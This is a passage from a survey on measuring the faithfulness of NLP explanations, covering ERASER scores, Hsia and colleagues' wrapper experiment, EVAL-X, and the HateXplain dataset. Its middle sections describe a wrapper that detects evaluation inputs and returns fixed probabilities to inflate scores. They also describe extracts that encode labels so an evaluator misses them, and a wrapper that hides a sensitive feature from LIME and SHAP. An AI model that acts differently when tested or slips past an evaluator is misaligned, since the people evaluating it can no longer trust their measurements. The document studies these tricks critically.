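Their test also replaces the probability of one label with the change in the model's whole distribution over possible next words, so it can evaluate generated text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also adapts ERASER's scores to generated text, by comparing the original output with what the model writes from the selected sentences alone and with what it writes without them. The scores measure how much of the original content the new outputs keep, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good, the reverse of ERASER's convention.

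In these experiments, models could often write plausible text without the selected sentences because they had learned relevant facts in training. As in the Joan Crawford problem, the evidence is also available elsewhere, but here it is in the model's parameters, so deleting text from the input cannot remove it.

Different faithfulness scores may also favour different explanations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey that still defines faithfulness scores by reference to ERASER, cites a finding that the explanations that do best on one such score may do worst on sufficiency. That score is based on the share of tokens that must be removed before the model changes its answer.

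## An experiment that raised ERASER scores without changing the explanations

ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores depend on how a model responds to texts with words removed, which it may never receive in ordinary use. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tried to change only those responses. Their paper, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, is named after the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Comprehensiveness rose sharply, although the highlighted words and the model's answers to whole texts stayed the same.

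### A detector and a wrapper

An evaluator calculates the two scores by running the model on three versions of each text: the whole text, the rationale alone, and the text without the rationale. Hsia and colleagues trained a second BERT model, the detector, to recognise which version it received. For the partial versions, the detector must also identify the label that the original model gave the whole text. In a task with two labels, the detector therefore distinguishes five cases: one for whole texts, two for rationales, and two for texts without the rationale.

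The training data is easy to produce. Hsia and colleagues ran the original model and an explanation method on every training text and took the top-scoring 10 per cent of tokens as the rationale. They then saved all three versions of the text, each marked with its case.

The last component is a wrapper, a small program that sits between the evaluator and the original model and acts on the detector's result:

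- If the text is whole, the wrapper returns the original model's output.
- If the text is a rationale, the wrapper gives the original label a probability of 1.
- If the text is missing its rationale, the wrapper gives the original label a probability of 0 and some other label a probability of 1.

The paper's example is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the whole review and 0.4 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper lowers the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7. The label, probability and highlight for the whole review stay the same.

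### Why the two scores trade off

Hsia and colleagues define sufficiency as p(r) − p(x), the reverse of ERASER's p(x) − p(r), so that higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The figures below use ERASER's definition, so lower sufficiency is better.

Let c be the model's probability for its label on the whole text, p(x∖r) its probability for that label with the rationale removed, and p(r) its probability with only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is c − p(x∖r), so it can be at most c. ERASER's sufficiency is c − p(r), where lower is better, so its best possible value is c − 1. With c = 0.7, the best possible scores are 0.7 for comprehensiveness and −0.3 for sufficiency. With c = 0.95, they are 0.95 and −0.05. A more confident model can therefore reach a better comprehensiveness score, but its best possible sufficiency score is worse.

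In the convention of Hsia and colleagues, the sum of the two scores is:

[p(r) − c] + [c − p(x∖r)] = p(r) − p(x∖r)

Both terms on the right are probabilities, so the sum lies between −1 and 1. In ERASER's convention, the same quantity is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. A wrapper with a perfect detector reaches the maximum of 1 on every text.

The model's confidence in its answer on the whole text cancels out, so the combined score depends only on the two partial texts. The rationale, however, was meant to explain the model's answer on the whole text.

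### Results

Hsia and colleagues tested random highlights as well as highlights from attention, LIME and *integrated gradients*, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. In the table, "Combined" is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

| Dataset and highlights | Compr. | Compr. with wrapper | Suff. | Suff. with wrapper | Combined | Combined with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
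| Films: attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Films: integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Films: LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Films: random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.77 |
| BoolQ: attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.16 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| BoolQ: integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| BoolQ: LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.26 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
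| BoolQ: random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The wrapper left task F1 unchanged at 92.4 on film reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ. It raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention on film reviews, and from 0.03 to 0.73 for integrated gradients on BoolQ. It also changed how the methods ranked on film reviews, putting attention ahead of LIME, which had twice attention's comprehensiveness without the wrapper.

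Random highlights contain no information about the model, yet with the wrapper they scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness for film reviews, against 0.38 for ordinary LIME. The published figures for random highlights are identical on the two datasets, so one set may be a copying error. But random highlights with the wrapper also outscored ordinary LIME on MultiRC, by 0.75 to 0.31.

Sufficiency changed much less on film reviews, because it had little room to improve. The original model's confidence in its label averaged 85.8 per cent with only the highlight as input and 77.7 per cent with the highlight removed, so comprehensiveness had far more room to rise.

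Most combined scores stayed below 1 mainly because the detector made mistakes. Its accuracy was 85 to 94 per cent on film reviews and 92 to nearly 100 per cent on BoolQ. If the detector mistakes a whole text for a partial one, the wrapper can change the answer, which presumably explains why task F1 on MultiRC fell by up to 1.1 points.

### Is the wrapped model a fair test?

The original network still produces the wrapped model's answer to a whole text, so a random highlight that did not explain that answer before does not explain it now. This holds even though the wrapped model is a different system and the highlight does control its output on partial texts, as one could argue in defense of the scores.

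An organiser could also ban wrappers. Hsia and colleagues reply that a benchmark exists to be optimised, and that effort spent on a good one should produce useful technology. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, took real advances in computer vision, whereas raising ERASER's scores took a detector and two fixed probabilities. A ban might not be enough, since a single network could perhaps learn to treat partial texts differently without a separate detector, though Hsia and colleagues did not test this.

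The experiment does not show that anyone's published scores are inflated. It also relies on keeping the original highlights. This limits the result for LIME, which queries the model with partial texts and might give different highlights for the wrapped model. Dylan Slack and colleagues had already exploited such queries in 2020, with a wrapper that hid a model's use of a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP.

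### Extracts that encode the answer

In hard selection, the extract can encode the answer, even though DeYoung and colleagues considered the method faithful by construction because the predictor sees only the extract. Suppose the selector reads a whole review, classifies it, and passes on only a full stop if it is positive or a comma if it is negative. If the selector and predictor train together, the predictor can learn this code and label every review correctly from a "rationale" that is only a punctuation mark.

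As in the Spielberg example, the claim of faithfulness by construction then holds only for the predictor. Sufficiency cannot reveal the code, because the predictor is fully confident when given only the full stop. A code like this might explain how ERASER's label-trained selector did well on FEVER without choosing any of the evidence people had marked, but the wording of the claims would explain it equally well.

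Neil Jethani and colleagues designed the *EVAL-X* metrics in 2021 to catch encoding. To compute them, researchers train a separate evaluator model to predict the correct labels from texts with random words masked, then test it on the extracts. Because the evaluator hasn't learned the code, it should do badly when an extract is only a full stop. If its accuracy is much lower than the original system's, the extracts are probably encoding the label. Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at a drop of 10 percentage points.

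They then found two ways to encode a label without crossing that threshold. Both use only the model's finished prediction, not any information about how the model reached it.

The first method counts how often each word occurs in training reviews with each label. If the prediction is "positive", it extracts the words in the review that are most typical of positive reviews. The original model's accuracy on film reviews was 92.5 per cent. The evaluator's accuracy was 61.5 per cent on one-token extracts, 83.7 per cent on ten tokens and 92.4 per cent on a hundred. The ten-token result was barely above the threshold and varied by about 5 points between training runs, but the evaluator reached 89.4 per cent with 20 tokens.

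The second method uses the evaluator to search for any single token that makes it output the desired label, then uses that token as the extract. The evaluator's output then matches the original model's every time. Without access to the real evaluator, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations and combined their votes, which was enough to avoid detection from about 50 tokens.

These results are less damaging to EVAL-X than they first appear, at least for the first method. Words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive, so an evaluator is not wrong to accept them. But it then measures whether the extract supports the label. Somebody who had never seen the model could choose the same words, which would be a convenient rationale in the strict sense.

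### Texts unlike the training data

The wrapper works because a text with words removed looks different from a whole one. Researchers call such an input *out-of-distribution*, meaning that it does not resemble the model's training data. This is a problem even when nobody is trying to raise a score, because a drop in confidence after a deletion may come from the loss of important words or from the strangeness of the remaining text.

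Sara Hooker and colleagues made this objection in 2019. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) agree that there is a problem but find the argument too weak. They reply that, for a particular trained model, replacing the words unambiguously caused the output to change. Training on partial texts might lead to a different response, but it would also produce a different model.

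Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike anything in that data, the model's output also depends on the random numbers that set the network's starting weights, the order of the training examples and technical settings. The researchers call explanations that rely on such inputs *socially misaligned*, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

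Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the evaluator replaces the word with a mask token, which never appeared in training, and records how far the model's probability drops. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it gives the mask 0.90, the word's importance is 0.05. After training from another random start, the model might give the mask 0.30, making the importance 0.65, even though it learned the same thing about "superb" both times.

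### Training on masked texts, and retraining

Hase and colleagues propose training models on partial texts to make such texts familiar. They add a copy of each training text with all but 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its words masked at random, and give it the same label as the original. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. They also compared ways of removing words, such as deleting them, masking them or making the network's attention skip them. Some methods produced less unusual inputs than others, but the choice of method mattered much less than the training.

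This is the most convincing remedy for accidental errors, since the evaluator still tests the model that people will use. But it has to be applied before anyone deploys the model, and Hase and colleagues do not claim that it removes every effect of chance. It also would not stop someone from deliberately using a wrapper to raise scores, because a detector could still learn to recognise partial texts even if the model had been trained on similar ones.

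Hooker and colleagues had proposed *ROAR* (RemOve And Retrain), which deletes the features an explanation method ranks highest from the training and test data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on inputs with missing features, the test inputs resemble its training data. But the new model is not the one whose answers needed explaining, and ROAR can only evaluate a large set of explanations together.

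Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) explain in *F-Fidelity* that retraining can also leak information. Suppose a method always deletes the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one. The retrained model can then infer the label from the position of the gap, so its accuracy stays high even if the deleted words were important. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning a single copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and using it to test every explanation method. For each test, they delete a random sample of the highlighted features, never more than were masked in training. The scores still describe the fine-tuned copy rather than the original model.

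The researchers tested the metrics by adding increasing amounts of random noise to good explanations, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. On images, ordinary deletion scores sometimes failed badly. In one test, their correlation with the correct ranking should have been −1 but was 0.81, meaning that the noisier explanations mostly scored better. The researchers' own method reached −0.60.

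On two text datasets, SST2 (sentences from film reviews) and BoolQ, the ordinary scores recovered the ranking almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the out-of-distribution problem "may be less pronounced in NLP tasks", and recommend the simpler scores for models that tolerate missing words. This is good evidence that deletion scores can detect added noise when averaged over a dataset, but weaker evidence about comparisons between explanation methods or about single explanations. It does not apply to the wrapper, which is designed to exploit partial texts.

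### Softer deletion

Another remedy is to partly erase words instead of removing them. A language model represents each token as a list of several hundred numbers. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) sets some of these numbers to zero at random, and the share depends on the token's importance score. A token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90 per cent of its numbers when soft sufficiency is measured, while it loses about 90 per cent for soft comprehensiveness.

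Soft deletion can also distinguish between two methods that choose the same two words but rank their importance differently. Ordinary deletion removes both words completely, so it gives the two methods the same score.

A method can get a better soft score by keeping more of the text, a flaw that Huang and Chan set out to correct. On film reviews with a Llama model, random importance scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores had the better soft sufficiency, 0.132 against 0.089. *Noiser* (2025) introduces an explanation method of the same name for language models and evaluates it by the sum of the two uncorrected soft scores, so differences in the amount of text kept could also affect its comparisons.

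Other researchers avoid deletion. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second language model to write realistic edits. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, look for a small change, such as a synonym or a misspelling, that makes the model change its answer. The two texts are nearly identical, but the model must have processed them differently, so a faithful explanation should change too. They describe this as necessary but not sufficient; random highlights would also change from one text to the next.

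### Comparing the metrics

Researchers can't choose between metrics by checking them against the true explanation of a network's answer, because nobody knows it. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) instead compare metrics by their *diagnosticity*, the probability that a metric rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. To estimate it, they pair an explanation from a method such as LIME with random importance scores for the same text, which they assume are less faithful, and count how often the metric rates the method's explanation higher.

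Chan and colleagues compared six metrics on two kinds of model and three datasets, using 8,000 pairs for each combination. For BERT, comprehensiveness had the highest average diagnosticity, at 76.7 per cent, followed by sufficiency at 73.6 per cent. The lowest was 8.1 per cent, for a metric based on whether deleting the single most important token changes the label. Deleting one token usually leaves the label unchanged for both real and random explanations, and a tie counts as a failure. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also needed only five runs of the model per explanation, while two correlation-based metrics needed 87 on average. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend ERASER's two scores.

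This recommendation is compatible with the wrapper experiment. Chan and colleagues tested ordinary models, on which comprehensiveness is usually higher for a real explanation than for a random one. Hsia and colleagues showed that modifying a model can disconnect its score from the quality of its explanations. A score can therefore be useful to a researcher studying an unmodified model and still be unsuitable for a public leaderboard.

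This test is easy to pass, however, and the result has not replicated well. In a similar test, where chance is 50 per cent, Zhao and Aletras found an average diagnosticity of 39.4 per cent for comprehensiveness and 34.9 per cent for sufficiency. Their soft versions of the two metrics scored 52.9 and 46.2 per cent. Different datasets cannot fully explain the gap between the two studies, because both groups tested BERT on SST, a set of film-review sentences, and comprehensiveness scored 75.4 per cent for Chan and colleagues but 40.9 per cent for Zhao and Aletras.

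The choice of explanation methods may account for part of the difference in results. Chan and colleagues included LIME and word omission, which scores a token by how far the probability falls when the token is removed. Both methods have the advantage on erasure scores that LIME had in ERASER. Zhao and Aletras used only methods based on attention and on signals inside the network. Their version of the scores also treats every rise in confidence after a deletion as 0, which can create ties.

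Their examples suggest another reason. In a clinical trial abstract about the drug aliskiren, one method repeatedly highlighted the drug's name, along with words such as "from" and "in". Random highlights covered a wider variety of words, and deleting them lowered the probability of the model's original prediction slightly more. The comprehensiveness scores, normalised by the effect of a blank input, were 0.853 for the random highlights and 0.813 for the method's.

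### Tests on large language models

Random highlights are hard to beat on newer models too. After correcting for the amount of text kept, Huang and Chan found that most methods outperformed random importance scores only when more than half of the input remained. On the corrected comprehensiveness metric, random scores averaged better than three of the eight methods on one model and two of the eight on another. Huang and Chan do not know whether the methods rank the top words wrongly or the models need more context. If the models need more context, a test that keeps only a few words would be uninformative however good the explanation was.

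Sun makes every method delete the same number of distinct tokens and adds a random baseline that deletes the same number. This controls for differences in length, but not for how unnatural the remaining text is.

A stricter test needs pairs of explanations in which one is known to be wrong for a particular model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such pairs by editing facts stored in a model. They might edit one copy to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first.

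They used this design to test seven metrics for explanations that language models write in sentences, with two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters and four tasks. No metric beat the 0.50 baseline in every measurement. The most reliable one, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the model's reasoning is paraphrased, was significantly above the baseline in five of eight measurements. Another metric, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.824 for one model on fact-checking but 0.280 for the other. Versions that recorded only whether the answer changed did far worse than versions that measured changes in probability, probably again because of ties.

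The edits may account for some of the low scores. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did on fact-checking, but did so less than half the time on analogies. In tests on versions of Qwen-2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the edits seemed to become more reliable as model size increased, but the metrics did not consistently improve.

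## HateXplain: word-level highlights from annotators who disagree

HateXplain applies ERASER's scores to a task where people often disagree about both the label and the words that justify it. Plausibility scores compare a model's highlights with human ones, so here it is not obvious whose highlights the model should match.

### Posts, labels and highlights

Mathew and colleagues collected 20,148 English posts from Twitter and from Gab, a social network with little moderation. They found the posts by searching for terms from existing lists of hateful and offensive words. After a pilot with 621 crowdworkers, they kept 253 for the main task. Three of them labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and named any groups it targeted. The majority decided the final label.

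| Source | Hateful | Offensive | Normal | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 708 | 2,328 | 5,770 | 249 |
| Gab | 5,227 | 3,152 | 2,044 | 670 |
| Both | 5,935 | 5,480 | 7,814 | 919 |

The experiments excluded the 919 posts on which all three annotators chose different labels. Nearly half of the Gab posts are hateful, compared with 8 per cent of the Twitter posts. A model could therefore improve its accuracy by recognising the style of each site, which no annotator would highlight.

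When the majority called a post hateful or offensive, two or three annotators highlighted the words that justified the label. They marked about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post in the dataset has 23 tokens. Posts labeled normal have no highlights, so the plausibility scores cannot cover a model's reasons for calling a post normal.

Mathew and colleagues tried to have the same people label and highlight each post, but this "was not always possible". Their paper describes annotators as justifying their own decision in one passage and the final label in another. Someone who had called a post offensive may therefore have highlighted reasons for calling it hateful. Such cases are hard to identify in the published data, which lists the highlights separately from the annotators' identity numbers and labels, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hatexplain*.

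Many highlights are predictable. The three content words that annotators highlighted most often in hateful posts appear in 30 per cent of those posts, and the top three for offensive posts appear in 47 per cent. A program that highlighted words from a list of slurs would probably agree with people fairly often, but its highlights would not explain another model's output, because they would be chosen without any information about how that model works.

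### Merging the highlights

To train a model on the highlights, Mathew and colleagues merge them into one target for each post. Suppose annotator A highlights the last three words of the invented post "Honestly those cyclists are vermin", while B and C highlight only "vermin". Each annotator's highlights become a list of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each highlighted word, and the first step is to average the three lists.

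The second step is a *softmax*, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. If a is a token's average and τ is a setting called the temperature, then in the usual form of the function:

weight of a token = exp(a/τ) / (sum of exp(a/τ) over all tokens in the post)

| Token | A | B | C | Average | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
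| those | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| cyclists | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| are | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| vermin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

At τ = 1, the exponentials are 1, 1, 1.40, 1.40 and 2.72, which sum to 7.51. "Vermin" gets a weight of 2.72/7.51, or 0.36, less than three times the weight of a word that nobody marked. Mathew and colleagues added the temperature to widen such gaps. At τ = 0.2, the exponentials are 1, 1, 5.29, 5.29 and 148.4, so "vermin" gets 0.92.

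A low temperature also removes most of the disagreement from the target. Dividing each average by the sum of the averages would give "cyclists" and "are" a combined weight of 0.40. At τ = 0.2 their combined weight is 0.07, so annotator A's wider highlight has little effect. Mathew and colleagues tuned τ on held-out posts, so the influence of a minority highlight depends on a technical setting. In normal posts, every token gets the same weight.

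### Training a model to attend to the same words

A model's attention weights also add up to 1, so training can compare them directly with the target. The comparison uses *cross-entropy*, which is the sum of each target weight times the logarithm of the model's weight for the same token, with the sign reversed. For the target at τ = 0.2, the loss is 1.61 if the model spreads its attention evenly over the five words and 0.36, the lowest possible, if its attention matches the target exactly.

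The full training loss is the label-prediction loss plus λ times the attention loss. Mathew and colleagues selected λ for task performance, which was best at λ = 100, and did not look for the value that gave the best explanations. A model that gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3 has a label loss of only 1.10, so at λ = 100 even a small mismatch in attention can add more to the loss than a wrong label.

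They trained two kinds of model in this way. One is a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, here in both directions, and has a single attention layer. The other is BERT, which has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of attention weights called heads. In BERT, this training adjusts the last layer's attention from a special classification token at the start of the text to each word.

This method trains the same attention weights that may later serve as the explanation. A model could learn to put large weights on the words that people highlight while other parts of the network still rely on something else. Better agreement between attention and human highlights would then show that the training had worked, but not that the basis for the model's predictions had changed.

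### Scores for the top five words

HateXplain uses ERASER's plausibility scores and its two erasure scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For scores that need a definite selection of tokens, the rationale is the five tokens that the explanation method ranks highest, because annotators marked about five per post. These five are often scattered across the post, so overlap F1 can be 0 even if most of them are correct, as with the alternating tokens in the ERASER example.

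Mathew and colleagues published these results in 2020. "With highlights" means that the model also trained on the human highlights.

| Model and explanation method | Accuracy | Compr. | Suff. | Overlap F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, attention | 0.621 | 0.278 | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 |
| Recurrent, LIME | 0.621 | 0.308 | −0.075 | 0.162 | 0.386 | 0.650 |
| Recurrent with highlights, attention | 0.629 | 0.281 | 0.039 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 |
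| Recurrent with highlights, LIME | 0.629 | 0.343 | −0.075 | 0.174 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| BERT, attention | 0.690 | 0.447 | 0.057 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.690 | 0.436 | 0.008 | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.747 |
| BERT with highlights, attention | 0.698 | 0.424 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 |
| BERT with highlights, LIME | 0.698 | 0.500 | 0.004 | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.722 |

BERT trained with the highlights had the best accuracy, 0.698, and its LIME explanations had the best comprehensiveness, 0.500. Those explanations also had the lowest overlap F1, 0.112, but their AUPRC of 0.722 suggests that they matched the human highlights better than the F1 implies. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.23, roughly the share of tokens that people marked. The explanations therefore ranked the highlighted words well above the others, even though their top five words rarely formed the same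 spans as the highlights.

Training on highlights raised every plausibility score for the recurrent network but lowered every one for BERT. Attention's AUPRC rose from 0.643 to 0.841 for the recurrent network and fell from 0.778 to 0.626 for BERT, even though the training was meant to improve attention. Mathew and colleagues report the fall but do not explain it. In later work, training a single attention head produced much closer agreement with the highlights, so the original method may suit BERT poorly.

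### Bias towards target groups

A classifier can learn to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate, and then flag harmless posts by or about its members. Mathew and colleagues measure this with scores that treat hateful and offensive posts together as toxic. Each score is the probability that the model rates a random toxic post as more toxic than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The scores differ in which posts they compare:

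- The *subgroup* score uses toxic and normal posts that all mention the group.
- The *false-positive* score compares normal posts that mention the group with toxic posts that do not. It is low if mentioning the group makes a harmless post look toxic.
- The *false-negative* score compares toxic posts that mention the group with normal posts that do not.

Each score is an average over ten groups, weighted toward the worst results. With two groups, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 would give about 0.67 instead of the ordinary average of 0.75.

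Training on highlights raised BERT's subgroup score from 0.762 to 0.807, its false-positive score from 0.709 to 0.745 and its false-negative score from 0.757 to 0.763. Mathew and colleagues attribute these gains to the group names that appear in the highlights. They write that bias fell on every measure, but the recurrent network's false-positive score got worse, from 0.662 to 0.636. These scores are averages across groups, and the differences between groups were large. Even the best model had a subgroup score of only about 0.7 for posts about Asian people.

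Closer agreement with annotators does not guarantee less bias. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues trained one attention head in BERT's eighth layer to match the words that at least half of the highlighters had marked. They applied the attention loss only to hateful and offensive posts. Overlap F1 rose to 0.539 and token F1 to 0.651, with an accuracy of 0.696. But the subgroup score was 0.714, lower than that of Mathew and colleagues' BERT trained without highlights.

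The highlights probably did not cause this low score, because the subgroup score stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 when Eilertsen and colleagues varied the strength of the attention training from zero upwards. Their set-up must differ from the earlier one in some other way, and the plausibility scores have the same problem. Without attention training, their chosen head had a token F1 of 0.122, while Mathew and colleagues reported 0.497 for attention in ordinary BERT. The reported improvement of 2.4 times over the best earlier overlap F1 therefore reflects both the training and differences in which attention weights each group used and how many words it counted.

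### Trading accuracy for plausibility

In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it learns to rely on people's highlights. The loss might be small if the highlights are good reasons for the label. They trained each model to predict the label from the full post, and also to give the correct label a high score when the input is only the human highlight and a low score when it is a random selection of words from the same post. They varied the weight on each goal to produce a series of models, then looked for those that no other model beat on both accuracy and plausibility.

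They tested this on HateXplain without the offensive posts, using LIME for the explanations. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the most plausible model gained 1.1 percentage points of AUPRC and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. A simple classifier based on word frequencies gained 7.0 points of AUPRC and lost 9.4 points of accuracy. On film reviews, some models improved slightly on both measures, so the trade-off holds for some models and tasks but not all.

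Of DistilBERT's two erasure scores, sufficiency improved by 0.25 and comprehensiveness worsened by 0.03. Resck and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations stayed faithful. But their method trains the model on highlights alone, so some of the gain in sufficiency may come from the model's familiarity with such texts, as with the models that Hase and colleagues trained on partial texts.

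In a direct comparison on all three labels, their model had a higher AUPRC than BERT trained by HateXplain's method (73.0 against 72.0 per cent), but lower accuracy (66.5 against 67.5 per cent) and lower comprehensiveness (0.40 against 0.53). These differences are small enough that the choice between the methods depends mainly on which score matters more to the user.

In 2021, Jacovi and Goldberg argued against training for plausibility, because an explanation method rewarded for convincing people may offer false justifications. Resck and colleagues reply that they train only the classifier, never the explanation method, so that the classifier comes to use better reasons. This is a good answer if the classifier does come to rely on the highlighted words, which only a faithfulness test can establish. The answer is weaker for methods that train attention and then present it as the explanation.

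### How much the annotators disagree

Mathew and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for the labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They note that this is much higher than in earlier hate speech datasets. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights. It also reports 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlights in HateBRXplain, a Portuguese dataset with two labels and two expert annotators.

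The average IOU between annotators' highlights (the share of all marked tokens that both people marked) was 0.35 in HateXplain and 0.67 in the Portuguese dataset. Two selections with an IOU of 0.35 have a token F1 of 2 × 0.35/1.35, or 0.52. In the 2020 results, BERT's attention scored 0.497 against the merged reference. The comparison is rough, because annotators are compared with each other and models with the merged reference, but a model with a token F1 of 0.5 may agree with people about as well as they agree with one another.

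Much of the disagreement about labels is over whether a post is hateful or only offensive. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that annotators disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. On 42.6 per cent of the test posts with disagreement, the annotators were split only between hateful and offensive.

They then compared the highlights of annotator pairs on these boundary posts. Among pairs who had chosen different labels, 58.2 per cent had an IOU above 0.5, and some had marked exactly the same words. The average IOU was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both averages are far above the 0.35 that Muscato and colleagues report, perhaps because they cover only boundary posts or because the two studies measured overlap differently.

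Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that these annotators saw the same evidence but set different thresholds for hate. They argue that careless annotators would have marked different words. Their conclusion is plausible, but the data supports it less firmly than the percentages suggest. An annotator who only skims a post with one conspicuous insult will probably still mark that insult. Also, the person who highlighted a post may not have chosen the label that the analysis pairs with the highlight, and some annotators may have been justifying the majority's label instead of their own.

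Models were also less accurate on posts where annotators disagreed. A BERT model trained on majority labels was right on 80.1 per cent of the posts with unanimous labels and 57.9 per cent of the others, a gap of 22 points. Training on the full split of votes left the gap unchanged, and a model with a separate output for each annotator had a gap of 28 points. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because when annotators split two to one, an annotator chosen at random would match the majority only 67 per cent of the time.

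Muhumuza and colleagues propose replacing the annotators' choice between hateful and offensive with a graded scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5. They also propose including annotators from the groups that the posts target, with fair pay and support. They expect a scale to reduce disagreement at the boundary between hateful and offensive, but have not yet tested this.

### What one merged reference can measure

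A merged reference can favour either of two reasonable highlights, depending on how the merging works. For the post about cyclists, a majority vote keeps only "vermin", while the union of all highlights keeps "cyclists are vermin". These are the token F1 scores of two possible model highlights:

| Model's highlight | Majority reference | Union reference | Closest single annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
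| vermin | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| cyclists are vermin | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each highlight matches at least one annotator perfectly but loses half its score under one of the merged references. A score against the majority measures how well a model finds the words that most annotators marked. It helps catch highlights that nobody would choose, but it cannot show that a model matching a minority of annotators has a worse reason.

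Such a score also cannot show why a model chose "hateful" over "offensive". If two people mark the same words but choose different labels, the words do not explain why their labels differ. A model that highlights those words has identified what is objectionable in the post, but the highlights do not show its threshold for calling a post hateful.

Muscato and colleagues propose keeping the annotators' disagreement in both training and scoring. A model can learn the split of votes, such as 0.67 hateful and 0.33 offensive, instead of a single label. Yes-or-no highlights can be replaced by graded weights that reflect how many annotators marked each word. They tested these options on two existing training methods, including one by Eilertsen and colleagues. The table shows versions of the Eilertsen method on HateXplain. *Divergence* is the distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators'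 votes, so lower is better.

| Highlights used in training | Accuracy | Overlap F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.180 |
| Union | 0.674 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.124 |
| Randomly sampled tokens | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.131 |
| Graded, first loss function | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.120 |
| Graded, second loss function | 0.687 | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.118 |

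Muscato and colleagues conclude that both kinds of metric give better scores with graded or otherwise less strict references. The first graded version supports this, with the best token F1 and AUPRC in the table and only a small loss of accuracy. The second used the same graded highlights but had the worst token F1, so the loss function mattered at least as much as the reference. With the other training method, which first trains BERT to predict hidden highlights and then to predict labels, the best graded version raised token F1 from 0.504 to 0.552 but lowered AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.435.

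The version trained on random tokens is harder to interpret. It had the highest overlap F1, 0.557, but did much worse than the majority version on the Portuguese data. The paper's description, "tokens randomly sampled", could mean tokens from the whole post or only from words that somebody had marked. If they came from the whole post, a high overlap F1 on HateXplain would be weak evidence that a model had learned from people's highlights.

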